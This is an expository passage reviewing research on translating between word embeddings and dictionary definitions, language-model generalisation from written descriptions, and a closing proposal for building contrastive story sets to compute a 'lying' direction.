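If word vectors and dictionary definitions contain the same information, a program should be able to turn one into the other. Hill, Cho and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary*, trained neural networks to map definitions to the vectors of the words they define. The networks could then find a word from its description, as a reverse dictionary does, and answer general-knowledge crossword clues. They matched or beat commercial systems on both tasks, so definitions and word vectors share a useful amount of information.

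*Semeval-2022 Task 1* (Mickus, van Deemter and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that tested translation from definitions to vectors and from vectors to definitions. The organisers gave participants definitions and vectors in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian, with 43,608 training items per language. Participants could not use other dictionaries or ready-made language models, which would have added outside information. The vectors included word2vec vectors, contextual embeddings from the ELECTRA model (for three of the languages), and vectors that represented only a word's spelling.

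One task was to reconstruct a word's vector from its definition. The organisers then calculated the percentage of test words whose vectors were closer to the reconstruction than the correct word's vector was. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Kind of vector | Test words closer than the correct one (best result in each language) |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 15–23% |
| ELECTRA | 35–43% |
| Spelling only | 36–42% |

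Mickus and colleagues write that in every submission, at least a third of the test words were closer to the reconstruction than the correct word was. Their table supports this for ELECTRA and spelling-based embeddings, but the best word2vec results are clearly better, at 23% for English. That is still more than 1,400 test words, so a reconstruction was usually in the right region without identifying the word.

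Teams did worse on the reverse task, writing a definition from a vector. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how many words and phrases a generated definition shared with the real one. No team scored above 0.07 in any language when the organisers compared each output with its own target definition. For some languages, a meaningless string such as ", or ." would have scored among the highest. One team checked 200 of its generated definitions by hand and found 52% irrelevant and another 23.5% too vague.

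The low scores have several possible causes. The data were limited, and counting shared words penalises a correct definition that is worded differently. Mickus adds in *Can a machine write a dictionary?* that a definition describes one sense, whereas a word2vec vector covers every use of a word form. Mickus also found that large neural networks can compensate for differences in vector quality, which makes it hard to trace a result back to the embedding.

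Mickus concludes that word embeddings encode something fundamentally unlike definitions. The competition's evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since mismatched senses alone could prevent an exact translation between embeddings and definitions that otherwise contained the same information. The competition paper instead describes the question as unsolved.

Later work has moved toward combining the sources. In *AMenDeD*, Gajbhiye, Bouraoui and colleagues (2024) trained a shared space for three kinds of vector, computed from a concept's name, sentences that mention it and its definition. A name alone cannot separate two senses of a word and works poorly for rare concepts. A definition can separate senses and describe rare concepts, but it usually contains only some of the information a program needs about the concept. The shared space gave better results than earlier methods at completing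 ontologies, which are structured collections of concepts.

By 2026, language models could place definitions of the same concept near each other without being trained for the task. After Durstewitz and Buehler removed the defined word from every definition, pairs of definitions of "rose" still had an average cosine similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.60 when a definition of "rose" was paired with one of "flower".

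Recognising which concept a definition describes is easier than predicting how its author will apply the concept. Durstewitz and Buehler also asked participants which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of each concept, such as a tall oak in a forest or a small orchid in a pot for "plant". They predicted that people would choose the description whose vector was closer to the vector of their own definition. The prediction was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People repeated their own answers 89% of the time.

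Most of this success did not depend on whose definition was used, because another participant's definition predicted the choice 60.6% of the time. The vectors therefore contained only a little information about how a particular person applied a concept. Always naming the more popular option would have been right for about 72% of the answers, but that requires knowing the answers first.

### Directions from written descriptions

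A written description can also guide how a language model generalises from examples. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five language models released by mid-2024, including GPT-4o, on the number game, in which players see numbers produced by a program and judge whether it would also produce a new one. They also created a version with cities, in which Frankfurt and Marseille might be examples of cities in Europe or in the northern hemisphere. Given only examples, the models mostly failed to narrow their guesses as they saw more. Llama 3 8B answered that the program would produce the new number in 85% of cases, compared with 24% for people.

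GPT-4o's knowledge covered almost all the relevant properties of the numbers, so lack of knowledge was not the main reason, at least for that model. When the prompt stated these properties, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two, GPT-4o's guesses narrowed much as people's do. The effect was less consistent in the other models. GPT-4o also improved when given two worked examples of the reasoning. Newer models usually reason before they answer, so they may need less help, but this experiment did not include them.

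The written properties helped partly because they supplied the prior preference that Xu and Tenenbaum's learner needs. They came from the same list of candidate rules that the researchers used to score the answers. Anyone who writes out such a list has already excluded grue-like alternatives.

A language model generated Scherbakov and colleagues' paired stories from a description. This moves the underdetermination from the list to the description, because many different pairs of stories fit the same description.

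A definition of lying could help to choose examples before anyone computes a direction from them, though what follows is a proposal and not a result. One set of stories would have speakers who believe their statements are false and mean to deceive, and the other would have speakers who are honestly mistaken. Honest mistakes are always false, so the statements in the first set would have to be false too, or the direction would partly measure falsity. A further contrast with misleading truths would be needed to separate the speaker's belief from the intention to deceive.
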